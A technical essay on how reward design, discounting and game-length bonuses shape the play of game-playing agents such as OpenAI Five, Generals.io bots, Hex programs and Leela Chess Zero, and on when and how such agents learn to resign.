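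The final potential can also create a new equilibrium. Grześ uses a game in which two agents make two choices each and both receive the same reward, which is 10, 9 or −10 depending on where they end up. If the designer leaves a large enough potential M on the worst outcome, ending there becomes an equilibrium. At γ = 1, any M above 20 is enough, because −10 + M is then more than the best reward of 10.

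These theorems don't determine which of several equally good moves an agent will learn to play. In a lost position at γ = 1, all moves are equally good for the loser, with or without shaping. A partly trained agent that has learned to protect its material might keep doing so there, which would probably lengthen the game.

### The rewards of OpenAI Five

These theorems do not cover the shaping rewards of OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 agent. Its designers subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's own, so a team that earns A against opponents who earn B ends up with A − B, and the opponents end up with B − A.

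This subtraction removes any reward that both sides receive equally. A bonus of 0.01 for every moment in the game would become 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, so neither team could gain from it by prolonging the game. But the timing of a defeat still matters. A losing team usually earns less than its opponents, so its reward after the subtraction is negative. This works like a per-move penalty and gives the losing team a reason to end the game sooner, while the winning team has a reason to prolong it. Discounting has the opposite effect, giving the losing team a reason to delay defeat and the winning team a reason to win sooner. The net effect depends on the sizes of the rewards, not just on the fact that they add up to zero.

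The designers also multiplied rewards by a factor that shrinks as the game goes on, which weakens the incentive to prolong a game to reach the stage that offers the most reward. However, if such a factor also applies to the result of the game, it reduces the penalty for a late defeat. With a factor that halves every 20 minutes, a loss worth −1 would count as −0.5 after 20 minutes and −0.25 after 40. A factor that shrinks at a constant rate like this has the same effect as a smaller γ.

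### The Generals.io agents

The researchers who built the Generals.io agents first used reward shaping and later gave it up. For *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), Straka and Schmid had a single graphics processor and a simulator that ran a few thousand steps a second. They downloaded 347,000 recorded games and cut them to 16,320, mostly by removing very long games and those without a strong player. They trained a network to imitate the moves in these games, then improved it through self-play for up to 36 hours.

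Self-play with only the game's result as reward produced a very aggressive agent. It spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could beat it. Straka and Schmid therefore added potential-based shaping with

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Castles are cells that produce new units. Each of the three terms compares the agent's holdings with the enemy's, on a logarithmic scale from −1 to +1. Equal holdings score 0, and having twice as much as the enemy scores as far above 0 as having half as much scores below it.

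The shaped agent built up its position, took fewer unnecessary risks, and clearly beat the unshaped agent in direct games. The difference was much smaller against the network that only imitated people, where the shaped agent won 73.6% of games and the unshaped one won 68.8%. After further training against a pool of its own earlier versions, the agent reached the top 25 on the public ladder and won 54.8% of its games against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program at the time.

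Straka explains in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that different weights on land, army and castles in the shaping reward led to visibly different players. One expanded harder, another hoarded its army, and a third went for castles. In theory, shaping should not have changed the style of play that the agent eventually settled on, but the theorem describes the best policy, and none of these agents trained long enough to find it.

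For the second version, Straka and his co-authors rewrote the simulator to run on graphics processors at tens of millions of steps a second. They dropped the imitation stage, the pool of opponents and the shaping. The final agent trained for seven days on four processors with γ = 1. During its two months on the ladder, it won 184 of 249 games against one of the two top human players and 25 of 42 against the other.

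It is less clear that removing the shaping made the agent better. An earlier version of the paper reported that shaped training became unstable late on, and Straka's walkthrough still includes that claim. But Straka and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a smaller board for the revised paper, and the shaped agents were still ahead on average after 48 hours. Two of the four pairs of runs were level, and in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 Elo points. Nobody ran the comparison for as long as the final agent trained, so a shaped agent might have done as well or better with the same computing power.

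The shaping in these runs gave the agents no reason to delay a defeat. Its potential depended only on army and land, with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero. The potential stopped falling once the enemy had 1.6 times the agent's army and 1.3 times its land. Beyond that point, the agent received no shaping reward until the game ended.

The walkthrough rates γ = 1 (no discounting) as one of the most important settings. According to Straka, an agent trained with discounting stalls when it is losing, to reduce its punishment, instead of gambling on a comeback. When it is winning, it takes risks that let the opponent back into the game. He writes that at γ = 1 the agent keeps fighting in lost positions and finishes won games safely.

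This agrees with the arithmetic, but Straka gives no figures for how often discounted agents stalled, how long they held out or how many comebacks they missed. The paper's experiments varied the reward, the learning schedules and the selection of training data, but not γ. The calculation shows that a discounted agent has a reason to stall, but how strongly a trained Generals.io agent would act on it is unknown, especially at a γ such as 0.999, where a 45-move delay is worth only 0.04.

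The Generals.io agents got some of the learning benefit of discounting from a setting called λ (lambda), which was 0.9 in the final agent. To judge a move, the training program compares what happened afterwards with the value estimate. With a small λ, it relies on value estimates from only a few moves later, and with λ = 1 it uses the actual result. In two long runs, λ = 0.7 was ahead for the first 70 hours before λ = 0.9 overtook it. The choice of λ affects how the agent learns but not what counts as a good outcome. If the value estimates for two losing lines are both −1, as they should be at γ = 1, no choice of λ makes the longer one look better.

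To save time, the program learned only from the quarter of moves whose outcomes differed most from its predictions. Straka points out that many games are decided long before they end, and that the remaining moves carry little new information if the game then ends as expected. Most of those moves are therefore left out of training. The agent gets little practice at choosing among moves that all lose, so its play in lost positions probably depends on habits it learned in other positions.

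Even with γ = 1 and no shaping, the training setup may have given the agent one reason to delay. To keep training games from running forever, the setup stopped them at 2,048 turns and gave both players a reward of 0, as in a draw. If the training program treats such a game as finished, an agent that is losing at turn 1,900 can turn −1 into 0 by surviving another 148 turns. Most self-play games ended well before the limit, but an agent that learned to hold out for it could also stall in games against people.

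## Rewarding long resistance on purpose

Straka set γ to 1 so that the Generals.io agent would gamble in bad positions instead of stalling. Other designers have built programs that try to lose as slowly as possible. Their main argument is that opponents make mistakes. If an opponent has a 1% chance of throwing away the win on each of the 45 extra moves in the slow line, the losing side escapes about 36% of the time. At 0.1% per move, it escapes about 4% of the time.

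An agent could learn to hold out against such an opponent from the result alone if its training games contained enough of these mistakes. But its opponent seldom makes them late in self-play, so the quick line and the slow line can both get a value estimate near −1. A reward for length makes up for the missing experience, but crudely, because it gives the same reward for 45 moves that any beginner could answer as for 45 that are hard to answer.

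Length can also help a program learn or search, because it often separates moves that the result alone leaves tied.

### Scoring a checkmate by its distance

Chess engines have long rewarded the losing side for delaying a forced mate, which is a line that ends in checkmate whatever that side does. A conventional engine gives checkmate a huge score, say 30,000, minus the number of half-moves needed to reach it. A mate in 5 half-moves is worth 29,995 to the winner, and a mate in 49 is worth 29,951. The loser's scores are the same numbers with a minus sign, so the loser picks the longest line.

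The winner needs this rule more than the loser does. If all mates had the same score, an engine could find a mate on every turn and keep choosing a move that postpones it. The loser's score is the winner's with the sign reversed, so the same rule also makes the loser prefer later mates.

Endgame tablebases, which store perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, often use the same measure. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, define depth to mate as the number of half-moves to the end when the winner takes the shortest route and the loser the longest. They compared tablebases with the play of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made only 36 mistakes in about two million positions with a king and queen on each side. But they counted a move as a mistake only if it changed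 the result, so a program could do equally well on this test without getting closer to mate. They left for later work how often Leela wastes moves in this way and whether it would run into chess's 50-move draw rule.

An engine's ordinary evaluations never come near 30,000, so it won't accept a forced mate to prolong the game if it sees any alternative. But its search assumes that the opponent replies correctly. If the gamble works only when the opponent misses a difficult reply, an engine that has found the reply scores the gamble as a loss at move 5 and prefers the loss at move 50, even if almost no human would find it. Scoring mates by distance therefore produces the longest resistance against a perfect opponent, but it may not be the best way to trouble one who makes mistakes.

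### Game length as extra information

Before AlphaZero, many programs judged a position by finishing the game from there with fast, partly random moves (a playout) and recording who won. In *Quality-based Rewards for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Simulations*, Pepels, Tak and colleagues (2014) argue that every such move makes the result less certain, so a short playout is better evidence than a long one. They therefore scored a quick win slightly above +1 and a quick loss slightly below −1, and moved long wins and losses closer to zero. This makes a program favour slow losses, although the scoring was not meant to wear down an opponent.

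With one second of thinking time per move, the program with this bonus won 62.8% of its games against the version without it in Cannon, a chess-like game, and 56.8% in a small version of Chinese Checkers. It gained little in Pentalath, where the length of a game is restricted. Pepels and his co-authors also tried the bonus in a program that receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before playing it. Its results improved in 7 of 12 turn-based games, but in Quad it won only about 45% of its games. The length of Quad games varies little, so the program may have spent time calculating a bonus that gave it almost no useful information.

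*Nested Monte Carlo Search for Two-Player Games* (Cazenave, Saffidine and colleagues, 2016) argues that a program should win fast to give the opponent less chance to escape, and lose slowly to give the opponent more chance to make a mistake. The program chooses each move of a playout by running smaller playouts for all the options. If these return only a win or a loss, many options tie and the program picks one at random. The researchers divided the result by the length of the playout, which broke most of the ties. In a tic-tac-toe position with a single winning move, the program found that move in 575 of 1,000 attempts without this change and in all 1,000 with it.

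The two versions played 500-game matches. When each playout contained one level of smaller playouts, the version that used length won 99.6% of its games of Breakthrough, a race to get a piece across the board. But with purely random playouts, it lost more than half its games in three of the four misère games, which reverse the usual winning condition.

Cazenave and colleagues used length only to choose moves inside playouts. When they built these playouts into a full search, the main tree still received only wins and losses. The setting they judged best at equal thinking time ignored length and stopped looking as soon as it found a winning option, which saved a lot of computation.

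### The depth heuristic

Cohen-Solal moved the preference from the search into the training. Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, replaces the usual terminal reward of +1 or −1 with +l or −l, where l is larger for shorter games. A draw is still worth 0. This "depth heuristic" comes in two versions:

- The additive version sets l = P − p + 1, where p is the number of moves played since the start and P is the largest number possible. In Hex, l is the number of empty cells at the end plus one. If P is very large or hard to compute, a typical game length replaces it, and l never falls below 1.
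- The multiplicative version sets l to a typical game length divided by p. A game of twice the typical length is worth half a point to the winner and costs the loser half a point.

Cohen-Solal expects game length to be easy to learn and repeats the argument that a player in difficulty gets more opportunities in a long game. To test the idea, he trained agents on nine board games for 48 hours per run and repeated the experiment 48 times. Agents trained on different rewards then played one another, looking only one move ahead. Each percentage below comes from at least 4,608 matches against agents trained on all the rewards in the comparison, with a margin of error of about one point.

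| Game | Plain result | Additive depth | Multiplicative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 49.8% | 50.1% | 48.9% |
| Hex | 33.3% | 66.1% | 60.4% |
| Clobber | 43.7% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Outer Open Gomoku | 33.0% | 41.4% | 74.4% |
| Amazons | 36.8% | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| Breakthrough | 39.0% | 69.5% | 40.4% |
| Santorini | 42.7% | 59.7% | 46.6% |
| Surakarta | 33.5% | 43.1% | 35.3% |
| Lines of Action | 50.9% | 57.1% | 46.8% |
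| Mean | 40.3% | 54.9% | 50.4% |

Neither version helped in Othello, where games usually end with a full board and so last about the same number of moves, leaving agents little to learn from length. The multiplicative version made agents worse at Lines of Action and barely changed their results in Breakthrough and Surakarta. In the three games that have a final score, Othello, Amazons and Surakarta, a reward based on that score did better than either version. In Clobber and Surakarta, agents also did better with a reward for having more available moves than the opponent.

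The average gain is large, but some of it may not come from rewarding length. Cohen-Solal's networks for the plain result limited their output to between −1 and +1, while the networks for the other rewards had no such limit. That difference alone could have affected learning.

Cohen-Solal's strongest Hex agents also trained with the additive version. On an 11×11 board, with 2.5 seconds per move, the agent won 91% of its games against MoHex-3HNN, the 2018 Computer Olympiad champion. On a 13×13 board, it won all of them. Athénan, a program built on the same methods, won 48 gold medals in five Computer Olympiads, according to *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025). These programs combine several new techniques, so their success doesn't show how much the depth heuristic contributed.

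### The opposition game

Win rates don't show whether an agent resists longer when it is losing. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) measures this more directly with the opposition game, which teaches an idea from chess endings. Each player has only a king, which starts on their back row of a small board. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opposite back row. If neither has won after a set number of half-moves (180 on the 3×9 board), the game is a draw.

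The game is simple enough for a computer to play perfectly, and many positions have a fast win and a slower one. The researchers trained AlphaZero-style agents on four rewards:

- The plain reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.
- The hand-tuned reward shrinks steadily from +1 for an immediate win, or −1 for an immediate loss, to 0 at the time limit.
- The rank reward depends on the fraction of recent training games that ended worse for the same side. Any win ranks above any loss, a fast win above a slow one, and a slow loss above a fast one.
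- The rank reward with a bonus gives only half as much credit for beating another game on length as for beating it on the result.

After every 25 training games, an agent played 18 games against the perfect player. The researchers scored these games with the hand-tuned reward and recorded the agent's shortfall as demerits. An agent that lost all 18 games instantly would get 18 demerits, and one that played perfectly would get 0.

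The agents with the hand-tuned reward soon reached perfect play, but they had trained on the same measure that the test used. The agent with the rank reward started more slowly because it first needed a collection of games for comparison, but then it improved quickly. The agents with the plain reward never reached 0. For a while, they let the clock run out against the perfect player, but at the end of training they still lost sooner than they had to, as one would expect from agents that are indifferent to the length of a loss.

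But the extra moves would not have saved any game against a perfect player. The test counts a longer loss as better play by definition, and it can't show whether long resistance wins points from an opponent who makes mistakes.

The agent with the rank reward and the bonus learned faster at first, then got stuck at about 5 demerits. In won positions it kept choosing moves that preserved the win but delayed it, until the game reached the time limit and ended in a draw. Its reward favoured fast wins throughout, but for at least part of its training that alone was not enough to make it finish games. Schmidt and colleagues report that aimless moves in won positions sometimes lost the advantage, which was one of their reasons for adding length.

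### Leela Chess Zero's moves-left head

Leela Chess Zero had a reputation for aimless moves in winning endings, which users called shuffling or trolling. The project's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (May 2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how much longer the game will last. Its first intended use was to guide the search towards shorter wins. The developers also hoped to use it in training games, to manage thinking time, and to show users the prediction.

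The prediction is separate from the value estimate, so the search can take length into account without changing what the value estimate means. For each candidate move, the search looks at how much the move is expected to shorten or lengthen the game. It then adds a bonus for shortening a game that Leela is winning or lengthening one that it is losing. The current documentation, Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, describes the settings that control this bonus:

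- The threshold is 0.80. Length counts only if the value estimate is below −0.80 or above +0.80. Where draws are rare, −0.80 corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.
- The maximum effect is 0.03 on the scale of the value estimate.
- The slope determines how much each move of difference adds before the bonus reaches its maximum. The documentation shows a default of 0.00, which is probably a rounded figure, since a true zero would switch the feature off. For the final of season 24 of TCEC, a championship for chess engines, Leela Chess Zero ran with a slope of 0.0027, at which a difference of about 11 is enough for the full bonus.
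- Two further factors, 1.65 and −0.65, make the bonus grow with the certainty of the result. It has about 90% of its full size at an estimate of ±0.80 and its full size at ±1.

Game length therefore doesn't affect Leela's choice of moves while the game is open, and Leela favors longer losses only when it evaluates its position as nearly lost. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson wrote in 2021 that the feature didn't seem to make Leela stronger but did reduce the trolling. He gave no figures, and he was describing endgames in general, not games that Leela was losing.

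### Breaking ties and trading away chances

Straka reports that discounting makes a losing agent stall when it should gamble, while Cohen-Solal found that agents with a built-in preference for slow defeats won more games. Both can be right, because a win rate covers whole games, including the opening and the winning positions. If a reward for length helps an agent learn faster and finish its won games, it can raise the win rate even if the agent misses some comebacks. Cohen-Solal did not report results from losing positions separately.

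It also matters whether length only breaks ties or can outweigh a chance of winning. The table applies several rules to the example with three choices and shows how often the gamble must win before an agent that maximises expected reward will prefer it to the slow loss. In each case, 60 moves are assumed to have been played, counting each player's turn as a move.

| Rule | Gamble must win more often than |
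|---|---|
| Result first, length second | 0% |
| Leela's bonus, if only the slow line receives it in full | 1.5% |
| Discounting at γ = 0.99 | 18% |
| Hand-tuned reward with a limit of 180 moves | 20% |
| Multiplicative depth heuristic | 20% |
| Additive depth heuristic in 11×11 Hex | 39% |

Of the rules in this table that Cohen-Solal tested, the additive depth heuristic had the best average, but it is the worst for a losing agent that has to decide whether to gamble. In 11×11 Hex, the quick loss is worth −57 and the slow loss −12, so the 45 extra moves remove almost four-fifths of the penalty.

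Cohen-Solal requires every win to be worth more than every loss, but this is not enough to prevent such trades. It would be enough if the program could calculate every line to the end, because each position would then be a definite win, loss or draw. In practice, the program relies on a network trained to reduce squared error. When similar positions sometimes win and sometimes lose, the network's estimate tends towards the average of their outcomes, which can be lower than the value of a slow loss.

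The rank reward has the same weakness, even though it starts from only an ordering. Suppose that half of recent games were losses, and that the quick loss ranks above 10% of all recent games, the slow loss above 40% and a win above 90%. The gamble is then worth taking only if it wins more than 37.5% of the time. The bonus for beating a game on its result lowers this threshold to about 23%. Giving no credit for length would lower it to zero, but would also bring back the plain reward.

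To rank by result first and length second, a program has to compare moves by their chance of winning and use length only to break ties. In the example, it takes the gamble at any p above zero and chooses the slow line over the quick one when no gamble is available. This satisfies the definition of a preference for late defeat without giving up any chance of winning.

Cohen-Solal's "completion" technique does this for results that the search has proved. Each position gets a pair of numbers. The first is +1 for a proved win, −1 for a proved loss and 0 for anything else, and the second is the usual value. The program compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. For example, a Hex program might have to choose between a gamble with a 20% chance of winning, worth about −34, and a proved slow loss, worth −12. It would choose the slow loss if it compared only the values. With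 completion, it chooses the gamble, because the gamble's first number is 0 and the slow loss's is −1. If the program has proved that every move loses, it picks the one that delays the loss longest.

All the agents in the comparison of rewards trained with completion, which may have kept the depth heuristic from doing much harm. But completion can't help when a loss is too far ahead to prove, as a loss 50 moves away usually is. Completion then gives both lines 0, and the choice between them depends on their values, with the 39% threshold. In the evaluation matches, the agents looked only one move ahead, so they could have proved very little.

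A strict ranking is also hard to apply to estimates. If a network scores two losing moves at −0.970 and −0.969, a program that follows the ranking literally would choose by that difference, which is probably noise, and never compare game length. The program needs some tolerance for such differences, but any tolerance gives up a few real chances. Leela compromises by keeping the maximum effect of length small. Length can then decide between moves with nearly equal estimates, but the program occasionally passes up a winning chance of around 1%.

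### Opponents who make mistakes

These experiments pitted programs against other programs, so they didn't test whether delaying defeat saves games against people, where the argument about mistakes should matter most. A direct test would start human players of known strength in winning positions against two versions of an agent, only one of them rewarded for prolonging the game. It would measure how many games each version saved and how long it held out.

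Whether delaying defeat makes an agent harder to beat probably depends on how it gains the extra moves. A person who is tired or short of time may well go wrong in a long game, especially if each move poses a new problem. But an agent can also gain time with a series of pointless checks, or by giving away its queen to put off mate by one move. Giving away the queen is then the best defence as measured by distance to mate, but it leaves the opponent with an easier position to win.

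## Conceding a lost game

A player who can only delay mate by giving away the queen could also concede, which means ending the game early by resigning. The agent with three bad choices could not do this. Suppose it can now resign, play the quick line (a loss at move 5), play the slow line (a loss at move 50), or take the gamble, which ends at move 5 and wins with probability p. If it learns only from game results, it will have no reason to resign.

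### Why results alone do not teach resignation

Resigning loses the game immediately, so it is worth −1. With a discount factor of γ = 1, playing on is worth 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning, and more if a draw is possible. This is never less than −1, so the agent is indifferent between resigning and playing on only if it is certain to lose. With γ below 1, resigning is worse even then, because discounting reduces the penalty for a later loss.

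An indifferent agent might still resign by chance, but training makes this unlikely. Early in training, most positions are still open and resigning does worse than almost any other move, so the agent learns to do it less often. Resigning has to become very rare, because an agent with a 0.1% chance of resigning on each turn would resign about half of all games that would otherwise last 730 turns, the average in Generals.io self-play. In lost positions, resigning and playing on both lead to a reward of −1, so training on those positions doesn't make resigning more likely again.

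Agents can learn to give up when giving up is penalized less than losing. *Learning to Bluff* (2007) describes a simulated card game in which a player can stay out and keep their chips, but can easily lose three by playing badly. The learning agent was losing chips and soon stopped playing, which the researchers called cowardice. They had to get it to play again because it could not improve without playing. In chess, resigning counts as a loss just as checkmate does, so a plain win-or-lose reward doesn't cause this problem. A designer who penalizes resigning less than playing on may reintroduce the problem.

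Many agents also have no resign action to learn. The network in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, chooses among 362 actions, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program whose network has 1,880 actions, all of them chess moves. Both programs do resign, but a separate rule determines when.

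The software that connects a program to its opponents may not support resignation either. The developers of GNU Go, a free Go program, explained in 2006 that the first version of the protocol it uses to exchange moves had no resign option. The second version added one, but GNU Go 3.4 never used it, so some developers of connecting software didn't support it. When GNU Go 3.6 began to resign, such software could crash or hang.

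### A cost for every move

A designer who wants the agent to learn resignation through its reward can add a resign action and charge a small cost c for each move. If the agent expects n more moves, playing on to the end is worth 2p − 1 − cn and resigning is still worth −1. The agent therefore resigns when

2p < cn

At c = 0.002 and n = 50 moves left, the agent resigns if its chance of winning is below 5%. With 10 moves left, it resigns only below 1%. This is reasonable, since playing out the last few moves of a lost game wastes little of anyone's time.

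The formula assumes that an agent that plays on will play to the end. If it can resign later, it can try something for a few moves with only a small penalty. Suppose it sets a trap that the opponent will either fall into or avoid within 5 moves, and that falling into it leads to a win for the agent at move 50. If the trap fails, the agent resigns with a penalty of only 0.01. The trap is then worth setting if it works more than about 0.5% of the time, so the 5% threshold is too high for this position.

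The per-move penalty c also affects positions that are not lost. At c = 0.002, the agent values saving one move as much as raising its chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. In an even position with 150 moves expected to remain, it would let its chance of winning fall from 50% to just over 40% to finish 100 moves sooner. It would also give up a certain win at move 50 for an attack that decides the game at move 5, if the attack works more than 95.5% of the time.

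In long games, the per-turn penalty c can make an agent resign when it isn't behind. Over 730 turns the penalty would total 1.46, so against an equal opponent who always plays to the end, the agent would do best to resign on the first turn. The designer could lower the total to 0.073 by reducing c to 0.0001. But in a lost position with 50 moves to go, resigning would then be better than playing on by only 0.005, and the Hex experiments suggest that an agent may well overlook such a small difference.

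A smaller penalty for resigning doesn't teach the agent to resign early. If resigning is worth −0.9, losing is worth −1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the agent can play on in case the opponent makes a mistake and still get −0.9 by resigning later. It would therefore learn to resign just before it loses, after the opponent has had to play almost the whole game.

### A threshold on the value estimate

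AlphaGo Zero's designers did not change the reward but added a rule for resigning. Before each move, the program searches ahead and estimates the value of the current position and of each move it has considered. It resigns if the estimates for the position and the best move are both below a threshold. The position's estimate is an average over many simulated continuations, some of them poor, so it can be low even when one move is promising, and in that case the program keeps playing.

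AlphaGo Zero's training program automatically set the resignation threshold to keep the share of false resignations, in which the resigning side could have won by playing on, below 5%. To measure this share, it switched off resignation in 10% of the self-play games, played them to the end, and checked how often a side that would have resigned went on to win. For example, if a threshold of −0.8 would have ended 900 of these games, and the side that would have resigned won 60 of them, the share would be 6.7% and the threshold would have to be lower.

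The rule was meant to save computing time. AlphaGo Zero searched for about 0.4 seconds per move and played 25,000 self-play games in every round of training. Resignation was allowed in 22,500 of those games, and if it shortened each of them by 100 moves, it would save about 250 hours of search per round. A human opponent might also like shorter games, but the designers set the 5% limit using the program's games against itself.

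The resignation rule is separate from the reward, so it doesn't make the agent choose riskier or faster moves, but it can still affect training. A false resignation mislabels the training data, because the program records a loss for a side that could have won. Training then lowers the value estimates of similar positions, which makes the agent more likely to resign them too. The games that the program plays out help correct this. Braun's program also has to continue some of its games to estimate how often resigning would be wrong.

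The rule also works only if the value estimate measures the chance of winning. Where draws are rare, an estimate of −0.9 corresponds to a 5% chance. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value of a certain loss falls below −0.9 only in the last ten moves, so an agent trained with discounting would have a reason to stall and would also resign late. Raising the threshold isn't a good solution, because the agent would also resign games it might win. A certain loss 50 moves away has a value of about −0.6, as does a game that will end in 5 moves with an 18% chance of winning.

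### Shorter games of shogi

Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Resign at the Right Time in a Game of Shogi?*, tested a threshold for resigning in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They had Suisho5, a program stronger than the best human players, play 300 games against itself at each of four skill levels. At lower levels, it more often played a move other than its best, but avoided extremely bad moves. The program already resigned in these games, but only when the opponent's winning probability reached 99.99%.

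To find an earlier point for resigning, the researchers looked at the largest deficit from which the winner of each game had recovered. They set the threshold slightly above the largest of these, so that a side resigns once it is further behind than any side that came back. The table gives the threshold in the program's own scoring units and the average game length in moves.

| Skill level | Threshold | Length before | Length after |
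|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 850 | 165.66 | 110 |
| 15 | 2,950 | 141.18 | 112 |
| 10 | 6,450 | 133.97 | 116 |
| 5 | 9,999 | 121.17 | 121 |

Games at the highest level became about a third shorter, close to the human average of 115 moves, while games at the lowest level hardly changed in length. Weaker players throw away bigger advantages, so the loser has to be much further behind before the researchers consider the game decided. How early a player can safely resign therefore depends on how reliably the opponent holds a lead.

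The safety of these thresholds is less clear. Pan and colleagues found that some losers had held very large advantages and lost them through mistakes. They based the threshold on the advantage a loser would reach if the program played without errors, which excludes comebacks that depend on mistakes, the kind that matter most against people. They do not report how many of the resigned games the losing side could have saved.

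### Learning from people who resign

A designer can also train an agent on human games, in which many players resign. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a chess program called Allie on 91 million fast games from the website Lichess. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words, and predicts what a human player would do next. Its vocabulary includes resignation, so it learns how likely a player is to resign in the same way it learns how likely they are to make a particular move. It also predicts how long the player would think and who will win.

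Allie resigns when resignation is more probable than any legal move and the value estimate is below −0.9. It learned to resign because people did, with no reward for resigning, so the argument that resigning is never better than playing on doesn't apply.

The researchers tested Allie on recorded games. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the player had continued. Because players continue in nearly every position, even a 0.1% rate can account for a sizeable share of Allie's resignations. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) uses a later test set from Lichess, in which players resigned in only 0.5% of positions. If this were also true of Allie's games, then among 100,000 positions Allie would match 432 of 500 human resignations and resign in about 100 positions where the player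 had continued, which is roughly one in five of its resignations.

The test counts Allie as wrong if it resigns a hopeless game, say, three moves before the human player did, so the result doesn't mean that one in five resignations would be a mistake. The test measures agreement with what one person did in one game, whereas AlphaGo Zero's check measures whether the side that resigned could have won.

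Dziwniel and Lu built on Allie's approach by adding the players' remaining time. They trained one version of a chess model with clock times and one without. With clock times, 29% of the resignations the model predicted were correct, and it predicted 45% of the actual resignations. Without them, only 20% of its predicted resignations were correct, although it predicted slightly more of the actual ones (50%). One likely reason for the difference is that people play on in a lost position if their opponent is about to run out of time. These figures are much lower than Allie's, but the two tests used different positions and different rules for deciding when the model resigns, so the comparison doesn't show that Allie is better at predicting resignations.

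Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, compared Allie with their own model, UniMaia-Aux, which adapts a strong chess network to imitate people. It uses a written description of the players, the game and, where known, the remaining time. They scored each model's predictions of resignation from 0 to 1, counting both false predictions and missed resignations against it. On positions from Lichess, UniMaia-Aux scored 0.73 and Allie 0.64. On positions mainly from in-person games, UniMaia-Aux scored 0.66 and Allie only 0.09. Allie had learned only from fast online games, and people may well resign at different points in a slow tournament game.

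An imitator also copies the habits of the players it learned from. *Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes* (2015) uses the number of games a player lost by resignation as a clue to their strength. Many weak players continue lost games to the end because they can't tell that they have lost or because they hope for a blunder. Professionals resign readily and may find it rude to play on. Allie takes both players' ratings into account, so it can learn this difference. But an agent designed to be a convincing beginner should often play on in a lost game, even if its opponent finds this tedious.

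### Resigning games that could be saved

An agent that resigns too early loses games it could have won, and it can also annoy its opponent. KillerzShot complained about this in a strategy game in *Hard AI keeps resigning*, although a player-made add-on turned out to be the cause. AlphaGo Zero's limit on false resignations helps only if the human opponent finishes won games about as well as the program does.

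dfan explains in *On the accuracy of winrates* that AlphaGo Zero's value estimate predicts the share of games the program would win against itself from the position. Older programs estimated winning chances from largely random playouts, in which the side that is ahead often gives the win away, so their estimates tended to be closer to 50%. The same resignation threshold can therefore make one program resign much earlier than another. Neither kind of estimate measures how well a person would finish the game.

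The error could be large. Against the opponent in the earlier example, who has a 1% chance per move of making a mistake that gives up the win, the slow line saves about 36% of games. An agent whose training opponents almost never make such mistakes might estimate its position at close to −1 and resign. Its record of resignations in self-play would look excellent, because it could have saved hardly any of those games.

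In handicap games of Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones, so a stronger program is far behind from the first move and may resign a game it could win. Hong, in *Oakfoam early resignation issue in high handicap games?*, reported that the program Oakfoam resigned such a game at move 142, which Hong thought was much too early. Another program, Pachi, had done the same until someone changed its resignation threshold. Pachi could win 5–0 against a weaker program that started with seven extra stones, and it would have lost all five games if it had resigned because of the handicap.

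One remedy is to estimate how the game will end if a person plays the rest of it. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict the moves and results of players at a given rating. They used it to choose moves for people, because the best move for a perfect player may lead to a position that a human can't handle. In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, these moves significantly improved the results of weak and intermediate players. For strong players, the model's moves worked as well as Stockfish's.

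Narayanan and colleagues did not study resignation, but a resigning agent could use the same kind of estimate. Its designer could base the resignation threshold on the predicted result against a player of the opponent's rating, rather than against a copy of the agent. The agent would then resign some positions against an expert that it would play on against a beginner. Allie's rule already works somewhat like this, because its value estimate comes from the results of human games and depends on both players' ratings.

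A player who is short of time may finish a game less well than another player with the same rating. Dziwniel and Lu found that people blundered on 11.6% of their moves when they had less than 5% of their starting time left. This figure covers all kinds of positions, so it isn't the chance of throwing away a won game. A model without clock data underestimated the rate at 9.5%. Adding the clock also raised the model's accuracy in predicting results from 60.8% to 64.9%, largely because of games decided by which player ran out of time. An agent that ignores the clock may therefore resign a lost position to an opponent who has only seconds left to win it.

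## What human opponents want from a losing machine

By the standards described so far, an agent resigns well if it gives up only games it would have lost anyway, but its opponent may have a different standard. Some people want a beaten machine to resign at once, while others want it to keep playing, or even to stay around while they enjoy having won.

### The complaint as an argument

Suppose an agent takes the slow line and its opponent objects to the 45 extra moves. Written out in full, the objection has five premises:

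- The position is lost.
- The agent's own value estimate shows this.
- The human wants the game to end.
- The human cannot leave without giving up the win.
- Sparing the human's time is part of the agent's job.

If all of these are true, the agent should resign, or choose the quick line if it can't resign. Someone could check the premises about the position, the estimate, and the human's wishes and freedom to leave. The people who build or host the agent decide what counts as its job.

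It can be hard even to tell whether a position is lost. Kaehler (2020), in *Three reasons we keep playing even when totally lost!*, suggests that chess players who have once escaped from a hopeless position remember it and keep trying. In the comments, one reader recalled a 1988 blitz game in which Garry Kasparov had a queen and a bishop against a lone king and allowed a draw by stalemate. Another had recently resigned an online game and then found, with a chess program, that the position was a win. A third pointed out that Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik both resigned drawn positions in matches against computers, with a lot of money at stake.

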